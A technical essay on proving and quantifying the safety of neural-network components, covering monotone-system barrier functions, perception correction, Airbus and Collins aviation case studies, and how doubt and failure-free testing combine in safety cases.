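Suppose a learned controller operates the signals at a junction. Each minute, a fifth of the waiting vehicles leave and up to six arrive, so a queue of x vehicles becomes at most 0.8x + 6. The queue starts with at most 5 vehicles and becomes unsafe at 40. With B(x) = x, δ = 34.5 and boxes of width 5, the box from 30 to 35 passes because the next queue is at most 0.8 × 35 + 6 = 34. All lower boxes give smaller bounds, and all higher boxes start above δ. This single evaluation therefore proves that the queue never exceeds 34.5.

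For a population model with two state variables, Alavi and colleagues needed 9 queries to a simulator, while a method based on Lipschitz bounds used a million. They needed 107 queries for 100 variables, and 13,666 queries and about 13 minutes for a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables if the number of boxes stays fixed, but splitting the range of each variable in two would produce 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ boxes for the oscillator network.

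The problem is also easier than it appears from these figures. In a monotone system, the run from the highest starting state under the largest disturbance stays above all others. If the starting states form a box, the analyst can simulate this one run until it reaches a state that is no higher in any variable than an earlier one. All later states then stay below states that the run has already visited, so the system is safe if those were all safe. The barrier function also describes which other states are safe, which could help monitor the system in operation.

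Many control loops are not monotone. A car that is closer to an obstacle brakes harder and is therefore slower one step later, so increasing one source of danger, closeness, reduces another, speed. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, extend the method to systems made of monotone parts. They train a barrier function for each part, add the functions together and use a matrix inequality to check that the connections cannot push the sum above its limit.

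A system can be divided this way if each variable's influence on every other variable always has the same sign. A car whose braking depends only on distance meets this condition if the braking never weakens as the obstacle gets closer, which a monotonicity proof for the controller can establish. The method treats the whole system as unsafe only when all parts are unsafe at once, so ruling out a failure of any single part requires a separate proof for each part.

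The first method assumes that the whole system is monotone, while the second assumes only that each part is. Both also assume that the simulator is accurate. A proof about the network alone cannot establish these assumptions, so the safety case also needs evidence from physics and measurements.

### Assuming the riskiest consistent state

Even a controller with a sound certificate can cause a crash if perception gives it the wrong state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reduce this risk by giving the controller the riskiest state consistent with the observation. Suppose a camera reports a gap of 30 m to the car ahead, and records show that true gaps from 22 to 33 m can produce this reading. The controller then acts as if the gap were 22 m. If the controller is monotone, it brakes at least as hard as it would for any other gap in the range.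 If it also has a Lipschitz bound of 0.2 m/s² per metre, it brakes at most 2.2 m/s² harder than it would for a gap of 33 m.

The safety theorem uses a set of safe states that the car can always stay in with the right control. It also requires a *risk order*, in which any action that keeps a riskier state inside the set also keeps every less risky state inside it. If the true state is among the consistent ones, the chosen state is at least as risky as the true state. The controller's action keeps the chosen state inside the set, so it also keeps the true state inside.

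Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it hit the car ahead or left its lane in 45, all in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8%. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state had been outside the estimated range.

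A Bayesian neural network estimated the ranges, and it gives a different answer each time because its weights are random. On test data, the ranges contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. With an 8.8% chance of a miss per step, the union bound exceeds 1 after 12 steps, so the theorem gives no useful probability for a journey. At ten steps a second, a limit of 10⁻³ an hour would require the ranges to miss the true state in at most about 3 of every 100 million steps. Wider ranges would miss it less often but cause more unnecessary braking.

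The risk order is also hard to justify for more than one hazard. Miao and colleagues combine the gap, the position in the lane and the heading into a single risk score. Cars at the left and right edges of a lane can have the same score, but they must steer in opposite directions to stay in the lane, so the risk order fails. The order is much easier to defend for the gap alone, because braking strong enough for a gap of 22 m is also strong enough for one of 33 m.

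## Aircraft applications

Aerospace companies have tried these proofs on networks that estimate bearing life, structural stress and braking distance. Each case below covers part of the safety argument, but none goes from a proof to a failure probability for an approved component.

### What European guidance asks for

In a concept paper, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, describes the evidence it expects for machine learning. Some objectives concern the stability of both the trained network and the learning algorithm. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data produce nearly the same network, so a proof about one finished network cannot meet the objective for the algorithm. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes two further objectives. Under LM-10, the applicant should verify the trained model against its requirements. Under LM-14, the applicant should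 use the test data to check the expected generalisation bounds, which limit the error on unseen inputs.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is preparing rules under a separate task, RMT.0742, which draws on a research project about representative data, generalisation and robustness. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote for the DATE 2026 conference, Kirov described the standard as still under development, so applicants should treat earlier outlines as provisional.

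Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarised the draft as it then stood. It looked for unintended behaviour in three places:

- **Generalisation** concerns inputs inside the operating domain but between the training points.
- **Stability** concerns small disturbances around the training points.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating domain.

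A Lipschitz bound for the whole domain limits sudden changes in all three places, but generalisation also requires correctness, which the bound cannot show. The outline also required evidence that the installed program keeps the properties of the trained network.

Aviation software developers normally look for unintended functions by checking that their tests have exercised all the code. Cofer notes that tests of a neural network can easily reach 100% coverage without revealing unintended functions, since almost every input passes through the same multiplications. He suggests starting with networks whose failure has minor effects, or with simple networks that have a few bounded numerical inputs. He would allow the simple ones even in the most critical functions, provided that developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense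 data. He thinks complex networks, such as those for vision, cannot yet meet this condition.

### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

EASA and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace published the results of their joint project ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) in April 2023. The project's test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong value does not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

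In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) verified this convolutional network by writing its stability and monotonicity requirements as linear constraints that an existing verification tool could check. Stability means that a small disturbance of the input cannot change the estimated life by much. Monotonicity, unusually, refers here to the sequence of values that a condition indicator (a measure of wear) takes within a time window, not to the estimated life as a function of one indicator. The result therefore does not prove that raising a single reading never lengthens the estimate.

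Both requirements should hold for all inputs, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points in the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which computes an enclosure of all possible outputs, with a search for counterexamples by simulation. Any point that neither method settles has to count as unproved.

The proofs therefore cover small neighbourhoods, and the claim about the remaining inputs rests on the assumption that the test points represent them. Kirov and colleagues left a mathematical bound on the error of this generalisation to future work. EASA's summary gives evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but no failure probability.

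If 300 test windows were drawn independently from the operational profile and the tool proved the estimator stable on all of them, this would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the estimator is unstable on at most 1% of windows. But overlapping windows from the same bearing are not independent, and a stable estimate can still be wrong by months.

EASA names the scalability of the tools as the main obstacle. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) releases the trained models, example properties and test data so that other developers can try their own tools on the same problem.

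### Stress in an aircraft structure

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) gives exact counts for a similar check at Airbus, which wants to tailor maintenance to what each aircraft has actually undergone. The network is a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of a simulation that takes too long to run in service. It predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads and has two hidden layers of 165 units. The tested networks were research prototypes.

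The requirement allows every load to vary by up to 5% around a test point. A predicted stress above 10 in absolute value may then change by at most 5%, and any other by at most 1. A point fails if any of the 81 outputs exceeds its limit. The team first ran adversarial attacks on each point, then tried to prove stability with fast linear bounds, and used a mixed-integer solver only for the points still undecided.

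| Result for 1,000 test points | Network trained for 2 epochs | Network trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by an attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved with linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the mixed-integer solver | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Total time | 17 s | 320 s |

The solver alone would have taken 267 and 1,091 seconds. The attacks found every unstable point, but the proofs were needed to show that there were no others.

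Ducoffe and colleagues describe the test points as representative of the operating domain. If the points are also independent, then with 95% confidence the first network is stable on 53% to 59% of operating inputs. The researchers note that such checks do not prove robustness over a continuous domain.

The network may be correct at the refuted points. Suppose a stress equals 3a − 2b, where a and b are loads. If both loads are 100, the stress is also 100. Raising a by 5% and lowering b by 5% increases the true stress by 25%, to 125, so even a perfectly accurate network would fail the requirement at this point. The limits also jump at the threshold, since a prediction of 9.9 may change by 1 while one of 10.1 may change by only about 0.5. Before retraining, the developers should run the original simulation on the counterexamples to check whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

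Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reports several attempts to make the networks more stable, including training on disturbed inputs and training with the verifier's bounds in the loss. For five problematic outputs, separate networks trained with these bounds lowered the success rate of attacks by 5–10%. She also lists limiting the Lipschitz constant through the weights as an option.

Refuting a property can be more useful than proving one. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the solver Marabou. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away, as intended, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The demonstration system also had a conventional backup planner and a monitor that chose between the network's plan and the backup plan.

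### Shifting a braking-distance estimate upwards

Airbus has studied surrogate models for braking distance since at least 2020. The physical model that authorities have validated is too computationally demanding for on-board computers, which need the distance to warn pilots that they may overrun the runway. If the surrogate's estimate is too short, the warning may come too late or not at all. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) calls this a potentially deadly hazard that certification authorities will not accept. An estimate that is too long can cause an unnecessary warning or make a usable runway appear too short, which costs money but does not cause an overrun.

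Ordinary training takes no account of this difference. In the Airbus data, Ducoffe found that networks trained in the usual way underestimated the distance on 53–55% of inputs, as one would expect if errors in both directions were about equally common. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, correct this by adding a constant to every estimate:

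1. Draw n independent inputs from a chosen distribution and run both the network and the reference model on them.
2. Find the largest underestimate in this calibration set.
3. Add that amount, t\*, to every future output, so that no calibration input is underestimated any longer.

The difficulty is that the developers use the same data to choose the shift and to support the claim about it. Their theorem deals with this by covering all shifts at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true probability of underestimation is at most the share of underestimates observed in that set plus a small remainder, whichever shift the developers choose. The theorem requires independent inputs from the distribution to which the claim refers, but it needs no Lipschitz bound, monotonicity or other assumption about the network or the reference model.

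With 181,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10⁻⁹, the shifted network has at most a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of underestimating. This bound includes an allowance for sampling error, calculated with Bernstein's inequality, that is much smaller when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, does not depend on how rare errors are and would give an allowance of 7.6 × 10⁻³ even for a shift fixed in advance.

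For this shift, an elementary argument gives an even tighter bound. The shifted network can underestimate on more than a share ε of inputs only if none of the n calibration inputs fell in the share ε with the worst errors, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 10⁻⁹ gives ε = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the published bound. At 95% confidence, ε is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The formula is the same as for failure-free testing, so choosing the shift after calibration does not weaken the bound.

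On a further 181,000 test inputs, the measured rate of underestimation was at most 10⁻⁵, which means underestimation occurred on at most one input. Labels are easy to obtain here because the reference model supplies them. About 2.1 million runs would support a claim that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ at δ = 10⁻⁹.

For two conventional training methods, the shift raised the mean squared error from between 5 and 6 to 112 and 142. If the average error was close to zero before the shift, the shift was roughly 10 to 12 units of distance. When the training loss included an estimate of the later shift, the final mean squared error was lower, at 94.

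The choice of distribution matters more than the choice of inequality. Suppose the developers draw inputs evenly from all weights, speeds and runway conditions, and heavy landings on icy runways make up 0.001% of the draws. The calibration set has a 16% chance of containing none of these landings, in which case the shift does not account for them. If the network always underestimates in these conditions and they make up 2% of winter landings at some airport, its failure rate there in winter is 2%. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require a domain wider than the operational one, which makes a claim based on evenly spread inputs harder to interpret.

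The guarantee also covers only how closely the network matches the reference model, not distances on a real runway. If the model's predicted distance is 50 m too short on wet asphalt, a network that reproduces it accurately will be too short as well.

### Proofs for the same estimator

A Lipschitz bound or monotonicity proof for the original network still holds after the shift and limits how the estimate can vary between calibration inputs.

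*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) instead uses the majoring points described earlier to guarantee an overestimate for every input. The claim is then no longer probabilistic, but the typical error in the Airbus test was several hundred units, far larger than the errors after shifting, although the datasets differed. The paper also lists a vehicle's remaining range and a structure's maximum load as applications. For these quantities, overestimates are the dangerous errors, so developers would need to guarantee underestimates, a change the paper calls straightforward.

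Airbus treats monotonicity as a separate safety requirement, because a pilot would rightly distrust a system that gives a shorter braking distance for a faster aircraft. Some inputs are discrete, such as the category of runway condition. The output has no slope with respect to these inputs, so an analyst has to compare the outputs for different categories directly. Ducoffe reports that an exact check with a mixed-integer solver took less than ten hours on a laptop.

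*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* (Urban, 2025), a tutorial given at Airbus, uses the same estimator to explain abstract interpretation for properties of single runs and of pairs of runs. Abstract interpretation replaces a set of inputs with a simpler shape that contains it, then calculates with that shape. The choice of shape determines what can be proved. For example, if f(x) = x and 0 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 1, bounding each input separately with an interval shows only that f(x′) − f(x) lies between −1 and 1, which is inconclusive. Also tracking the difference x′ − x shows that f(x′) − f(x) lies between 0 and 1, which proves monotonicity. The tutorial is about methods, so it adds no failure probability to the Airbus results.

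### Bounding the error in every region

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a Collins method that aims to bound a neural network's error on all inputs. The method divides a bounded, low-dimensional input space into regions and uses an abstract-interpretation solver to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Where the proof fails, the method obtains new data and splits the region further, following rules that keep the amount of new data small. Clavière reports that the method verified an avionics function.

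If every region passes, the error is below the threshold for any operational profile, and the result does not depend on a confidence level. This is a much stronger claim than a statistical generalisation bound, which usually concerns the average error. Any regions that remain open add to the uncertified mass.

The claim still depends on what the developers know about the function being learned between the points where they have correct values. They need a formula for it that the solver can bound, or else they need to know a Lipschitz bound or that the function is monotonic, as for certified balls and the corner check. The function must also be continuous, or nearly so. If the correct distance jumps by 10 m at some speed, a continuous network must be wrong by about 5 m next to the jump. With a threshold of 4 m, the region around the jump fails however finely the method divides it. An assessor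 should ask which of these assumptions the developers made and what supports them.

An operating domain defined as a box, with a separate range for each input, can include combinations that never occur, such as a high altitude with a high air pressure. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes approximating the domain by a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains a set of points. Existing tools can work with convex hulls directly. However, if the points come from recorded flights, future flights may fall outside the hull.

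*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* avoids gaps by making the number of inputs finite. The developers round all inputs to a grid, compare the network with a formal reference at every grid point and store corrections for any deviations in a lookup table. The paper claims a generalisation gap of exactly zero for these inputs and argues that this automatically satisfies LM-14. Four inputs with 100 values each require 100 million runs, which is feasible, but ten such inputs would require 10²⁰.

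The claim of zero error does not cover error from rounding the input. Suppose an aircraft brakes at 2.5 m/s², so its braking distance from speed v is v²/5. At 70.4 m/s it needs 991 m, but a component that rounds the speed to 70 m/s returns 980 m, which is 11 m too short even though the table is correct. Because braking distance increases with speed, the developers can prevent such underestimates by always rounding the speed up. The component then returns 1,008 m, which errs in the safe direction.

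## Assembling and assessing the safety argument

### From the system target down to the proof

The safety argument must start from the hazard, even though developers often have a proof first, because they can derive the pfd the component needs only from the system's target. Suppose a railway operator tolerates at most 10⁻⁶ overruns of a stop signal per hour. The train brakes for such a signal five times an hour, and when the learned estimate is dangerously short, a conventional protection system fails to stop the train one time in 1,000. The estimator's pfd can then be at most 10⁻⁶/(5 × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

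The backup's failure rate must apply to the occasions when the estimator has failed. If both systems read the same speed sensor, the backup might fail on one in 100 of those occasions, and the permitted pfd falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues call dividing a target between two channels an open challenge because a demand that is hard for one channel is often hard for the other.

To derive component targets, Dong and colleagues first search for hazards with an extended form of HAZOP, a systematic hazard identification method, and then use fault trees to calculate how component failures combine. To decide what risk is tolerable, they suggest comparing the system with one that doesn't use machine learning, or with human performance.

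The division can also change later. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* reports that a review of the whole plant showed 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted this figure, and extensive testing later supported it. Developers should therefore check whether the rest of the system could tolerate a weaker component before asking for a stronger proof.

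Suppose the developers have trusted stopping distances for most of the 2,500 rectangles that make up the operating domain, and that 120 of 1,000,000 recorded braking demands lie outside the certified ones. The argument then looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁻⁶ overruns per hour | Fault tree and number of signals per hour | The backup's failure rate applies when the estimate is too short |
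| The estimator's pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ | The three claims below, with an allowance for doubt | Future demands follow the recorded profile |
| No dangerous estimate occurs in the certified region | Trusted distances and proven slope bounds | The true distance changes no faster than assumed |
| The installed program keeps the proven bounds | Independent check of the certificate, rounding allowance, checksums | The checker and the compiler work correctly |
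| At most 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ of demands lie outside the region, at 95% confidence | The 1,000,000 recorded demands | The demands are independent, and the developers fixed the region first |

### Published templates

Dong and colleagues provide templates for the component's part of such an argument. The templates support a claim about the probability of misclassification. Their central argument concerns the rigour of the four steps in the cell-based reliability model: dividing the input space, estimating the profile, estimating each cell's failure rate and combining the results.

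A Lipschitz or monotonicity proof makes three of these steps easier to defend. The developers need only the total probability outside the certified region, not the probability of every cell. The failure rate inside the region is zero if the assumptions hold, and the developers can add up the results without assuming that errors in thousands of cells are independent. The first step becomes harder, because the developers have to justify their assumptions about how the true answer behaves throughout each cell.

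In the framework of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor first gains some confidence in a bound on the pfd from development evidence, including formal verification. Operational data then raise that confidence through *conservative Bayesian inference*. This method needs only partial prior knowledge, such as "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴", rather than the complete prior distribution that ordinary Bayesian inference needs. It calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with this statement could produce.

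Zhao and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a certified region of intervals on a line. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the pfd is at most ε, the share of the line outside the region. They call this a lower bound, but their formula correctly gives an upper bound. They assign a doubt of 1 − θ to the assumptions that the verifier is correct and that the true label is constant in each interval. The bound also requires the network to classify the centre of each interval correctly.

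Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer safety case templates for autonomous systems, with room to record objections as well as support. They call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a measured stop 300 m longer than the estimate. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as not knowing which version of the solver produced the certificate. One of their patterns keeps statistical uncertainty separate from doubt about assumptions, then combines the two in an explicit step. They describe the rules for this step as a research topic and expect many safety cases to use qualitative judgement instead.

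### Doubt about the proof

*Doubt* is the probability that a proof, or an assumption it relies on, is wrong. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 does not specify how confident an assessor must be in a claimed failure probability. A British study group had discussed requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", by analogy with the established rule for risk, but nobody had adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

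Suppose the assessor assigns a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the true stopping distance changing faster than assumed, 2 × 10⁻⁴ to an error in the trusted distances, 2 × 10⁻⁴ to a relevant difference between the proved and installed programs, and 1 × 10⁻⁴ to an error in the checker. Any one of these errors invalidates the argument, so the total doubt x is at most the sum of their probabilities, 10⁻³, even if the errors are related. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) no longer adds doubts as a general rule, because doing so leaves little confidence at the top of a large argument. Adding doubts is still appropriate for a step like this one, where every assumption is necessary.

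The individual numbers have to be estimated, because no formula supplies them. Zhao and colleagues suggest using structured expert judgement and statistics on the reliability of verification tools, but they regard the problem as unsolved. The false certificates described earlier make it hard to defend a doubt of 10⁻⁴ for an unverified tool.

Without test results, even a small doubt dominates the outcome. If the argument is valid, the pfd is at most ε. If it is invalid, the pfd could be as high as 1. The expected pfd, which is the assessor's probability that the next demand fails, is then at most

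(1 − x) · ε + x.

With ε = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and x = 10⁻³, this is 1.14 × 10⁻³, almost six times the permitted value. In another example, from Bishop and colleagues, an expert who believes the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ must be 99.91% sure of it to treat 10⁻³ as a safe figure.

### How failure-free demands reduce the effect of doubt

Consider first the case in which all 2,500 rectangles pass. If the proof and its assumptions hold, the pfd is zero on the operating domain. With probability x they do not hold, and the pfd is some unknown p. A component with that pfd passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the expected pfd after n failure-free demands is

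x · E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] / ((1 − x) + x · E[(1 − p)ⁿ]),

where E is the average over the values of p that the assessor considers possible if the argument is invalid. The assessor doesn't have to specify these values. Removing the second term of the denominator can only raise the result, and p(1 − p)ⁿ can never exceed its maximum, which is about 1/(e · (n + 1)) and occurs at p = 1/(n + 1). The expected pfd is therefore at most about

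x / ((1 − x) · e · (n + 1)).

For x = 10⁻³ and n = 10,000, this is 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. The same tests without a proof would give an expected pfd of about 10⁻⁴ under a uniform prior. If the argument is invalid, the worst case is a pfd near 1/n, because a much higher pfd would probably have caused a failure during the tests and a much lower one would do little harm.

If a valid argument ensures only that the pfd is at most ε, the good case may also fail occasionally. It passes the tests with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which replaces the 1 in the denominator. The bound becomes

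ε + x / ((1 − x) · e · (n + 1) · (1 − ε)ⁿ).

With ε = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, the last factor is 0.25, and doubt adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This figure can be tightened, because doubt adds only the amount by which p exceeds ε. Maximising (p − ε)(1 − p)ⁿ instead of p(1 − p)ⁿ cancels the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ almost exactly and reduces the addition to 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. For a claim of 0.0005, a doubt of 1% and 50 demands, the tighter formula gives a worst case of 0.000574, compared with the 0.000573 that Bishop and colleagues calculate.

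The following table shows the most that doubt can add to ε according to the tighter formula:

| Doubt x | No tests | 100 failure-free demands | 10,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻² | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20% | 0.2 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

After 10,000 demands, a doubt of 20% instead of 0.1% matters little for a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. With a doubt of 0.1%, only six failure-free demands would bring the train's estimator within its target. An assessor should be suspicious of the formula's inputs when so few demands are enough. The formula depends on an honest estimate of the doubt, independent demands from the operational profile, and an *oracle* (the means of deciding whether a test output is correct) that never overlooks a failure.

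### A confidence level is not a doubt

The bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ on the uncertified mass has a confidence level of 95%. Adding the remaining 5% to the doubt would be a mistake, because the confidence level is how often the sampling method gives a true bound, while doubt is the probability that this particular argument is wrong.

The confidence level of a claim can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 99 of every 100 components from a supplier have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly 10⁻³ and the hundredth never fails. If a component handles 2,995 test demands without failure, the test supports the claim that its pfd is below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. The perfect component always passes this test, but so do about five of the other 99 (5%). The claim is therefore false for 83% of the components that pass.

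Bishop and colleagues make the same simplification as Ladkin when they describe 99% confidence after 4,602 failure-free demands as a probability of 0.01 that the pfd exceeds 10⁻³. That probability is correct for an assessor with a uniform prior, but not in general.

Setting x to 5% would add about 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the bound under the simpler formula, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ under the tighter one. Both are small compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the larger would use up most of a target of 10⁻⁵. The addition also has no clear meaning. It is unjustified without a prior, and it treats a slight underestimate of the uncertified mass as if the pfd could then have any value.

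A simpler precaution is to raise the confidence level to 99.9%, which increases the bound on the uncertified mass only to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Alternatively, the assessor can state a prior for the uncertified mass. With a uniform prior, the expected mass is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which can replace ε when calculating the expected pfd.

### Possible perfection

These formulas never give a bound below ε, however many demands the estimator passes, because the worst prior places the pfd of a valid case at exactly ε. To claim a bound below ε, the assessor must assign some prior probability to the component never failing. If that probability is 0.5, 10,000 failure-free demands reduce the bound from 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

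Bishop and colleagues also derive a formula for this case, but it is not conservative for long tests. It assumes that the worst imperfect component that meets the bound has a pfd of ε. Such a component is very unlikely after 100,000 failure-free demands, so the formula gives less than 10⁻⁸. But a component with a pfd near 10⁻⁵ could easily have passed, and a prior that allows for it gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. As Bishop and colleagues say, enough failure-free demands eventually make the assessor almost sure that the component is perfect, but more are needed if the prior gives more weight to extremely small pfds.

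Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain when a belief in perfection is reasonable. By "perfection" they mean only that a component never causes a critical failure, so it may still violate minor requirements. Their example is again Sizewell B. The software-based channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The hardwired channel does much less and is simple enough that someone could plausibly make that claim, although a regulator would accept only a probability that the claim is true.

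If channel A has a known pfd of p_A and channel B has a known probability p_B of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most p_A × p_B. The multiplication is valid because B's design fixes whether it is perfect, whereas A's failure depends on which demand arrives. The bound assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

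An assessor does not know the two values, and beliefs about one usually depend on beliefs about the other. Suppose there is a 90% probability that the development team is good, in which case the values are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and a 10% probability that it is poor, in which case they are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Multiplying the average values gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the products is 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as high. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also restrict the product bound to special cases in which channel B is simple enough that it could be perfect.

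Researchers disagree about whether possible perfection is achievable for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers of safety-critical networks should aim for it, by which they meant removing every error that better training or a better architecture could remove. Bensalem and colleagues, who included Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang from the earlier paper, concluded in 2023 that failures of networks are too easy to find and that a perfect or possibly perfect model seems unlikely for a real-world application. They also doubt that developers can reach ultra-high reliability without the specifications available for conventional software.

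The objection is convincing for a network that recognises objects in camera images, because nobody can write down what it should do for every image. It is weaker for a small network and one narrow property. "The estimate is never more than 200 m too short on this domain" fully specifies what the network must do to avoid the train's dangerous failure. If all 2,500 rectangles pass, the case for perfection consists of a proof, which a small program can check, and assumptions, which a brake engineer can judge.

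*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* points out that such a claim also helps to assess the chance that a single system will never fail in its lifetime. With a doubt of 10⁻³, the probability of any failure on the domain is at most 10⁻³, however many demands there are. Multiplying the expected pfd of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ by a million demands would give a much weaker bound of 3.7%.

### When the proof and the tests share an error

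When a safety case supports a claim with both a proof and a test campaign, the doubts about each can be multiplied only if they are independent. If the doubt is 10⁻³ for the proof and 10⁻² for the tests, multiplying them gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ that both are wrong. Without independence, that probability can be as high as the smaller doubt, 10⁻³, which is 100 times greater. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two arguments that each provide 49% confidence. If the doubts are independent, multiplying the 51% doubts gives 74% confidence in the combination, but otherwise it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

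The most likely common cause is the specification. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model an argument with one part based on a proof and another on failure-free testing. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too. They conservatively assume that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. In one plausible example, adding the second part still reduced the doubt to a third.

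A successful proof can also increase the doubt. Suppose that, after long testing, the assessor assigns 98% to a safe component with a correct specification and oracle, 1% to a safe component with both wrong, and 1% to a dangerous component with both wrong. The doubt is then 1%. Suppose also that the verifier runs out of time on half of the safe components when the specification is correct, but always succeeds when the specification is wrong. After a successful proof, the relative weights are 49, 1 and 1, so the doubt is almost 2%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens in real assessments. Even so, a surprisingly quick proof is a good reason to check that the domain isn't empty.

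The worst-case formula also combines a proof with tests, and an error shared by both can invalidate it. Suppose the developers obtain both the trusted distances and the correct answers for the tests from one simulator, which underestimates stopping distances on wet rails. No number of these tests can then reveal the error. Even if the shared error accounts for only 10⁻⁵ of the total doubt of 10⁻³, the bound for the fully certified estimator rises from 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁵. If it accounts for 5 × 10⁻⁴, the estimator misses its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Measured stops from a real train are therefore more useful than additional simulated ones.

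### Evidence used twice and proofs that exclude no failure

An assessor can count the same test results twice without noticing. Suppose an expert starts with a doubt of 10% and lowers that doubt to 0.1% after seeing 10,000 failure-free demands. If the assessor puts 0.1% into the formula together with the same 10,000 demands, the result is 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. The correct calculation starts from 10% and gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, 110 times higher. The expert should therefore record the doubt before seeing the test results.

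The developers should also keep the data sets separate. They selected the trusted inputs at the centres of certified balls because the network got them right, so these inputs do not count as new test demands. The recorded demands used to measure the uncertified mass can serve as tests only if someone has checked the network's answers against the correct ones.

A more basic error is to let a proof lower the pfd when it excludes no dangerous failure. A network that always outputs zero is provably monotonic. An assessor who is 99.9% sure of that proof might set x to 10⁻³, even though the network fails on almost every demand. x must be the doubt about the whole argument that failures are absent or rare, including doubt about the trusted answers and about how the true function behaves between them. If the property excludes no failure even when combined with the trusted answers and the assumptions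 about the true function, the assessor must leave the proof out of the calculation and base the pfd claim on the tests alone.

### Questions for the assessor, in order

The order saves effort, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. **Which hazard does the claim concern, and what pfd does the system need?** The definition of failure must include every output that can lead to the hazard. The backup's failure rate must apply when the learned component has failed.
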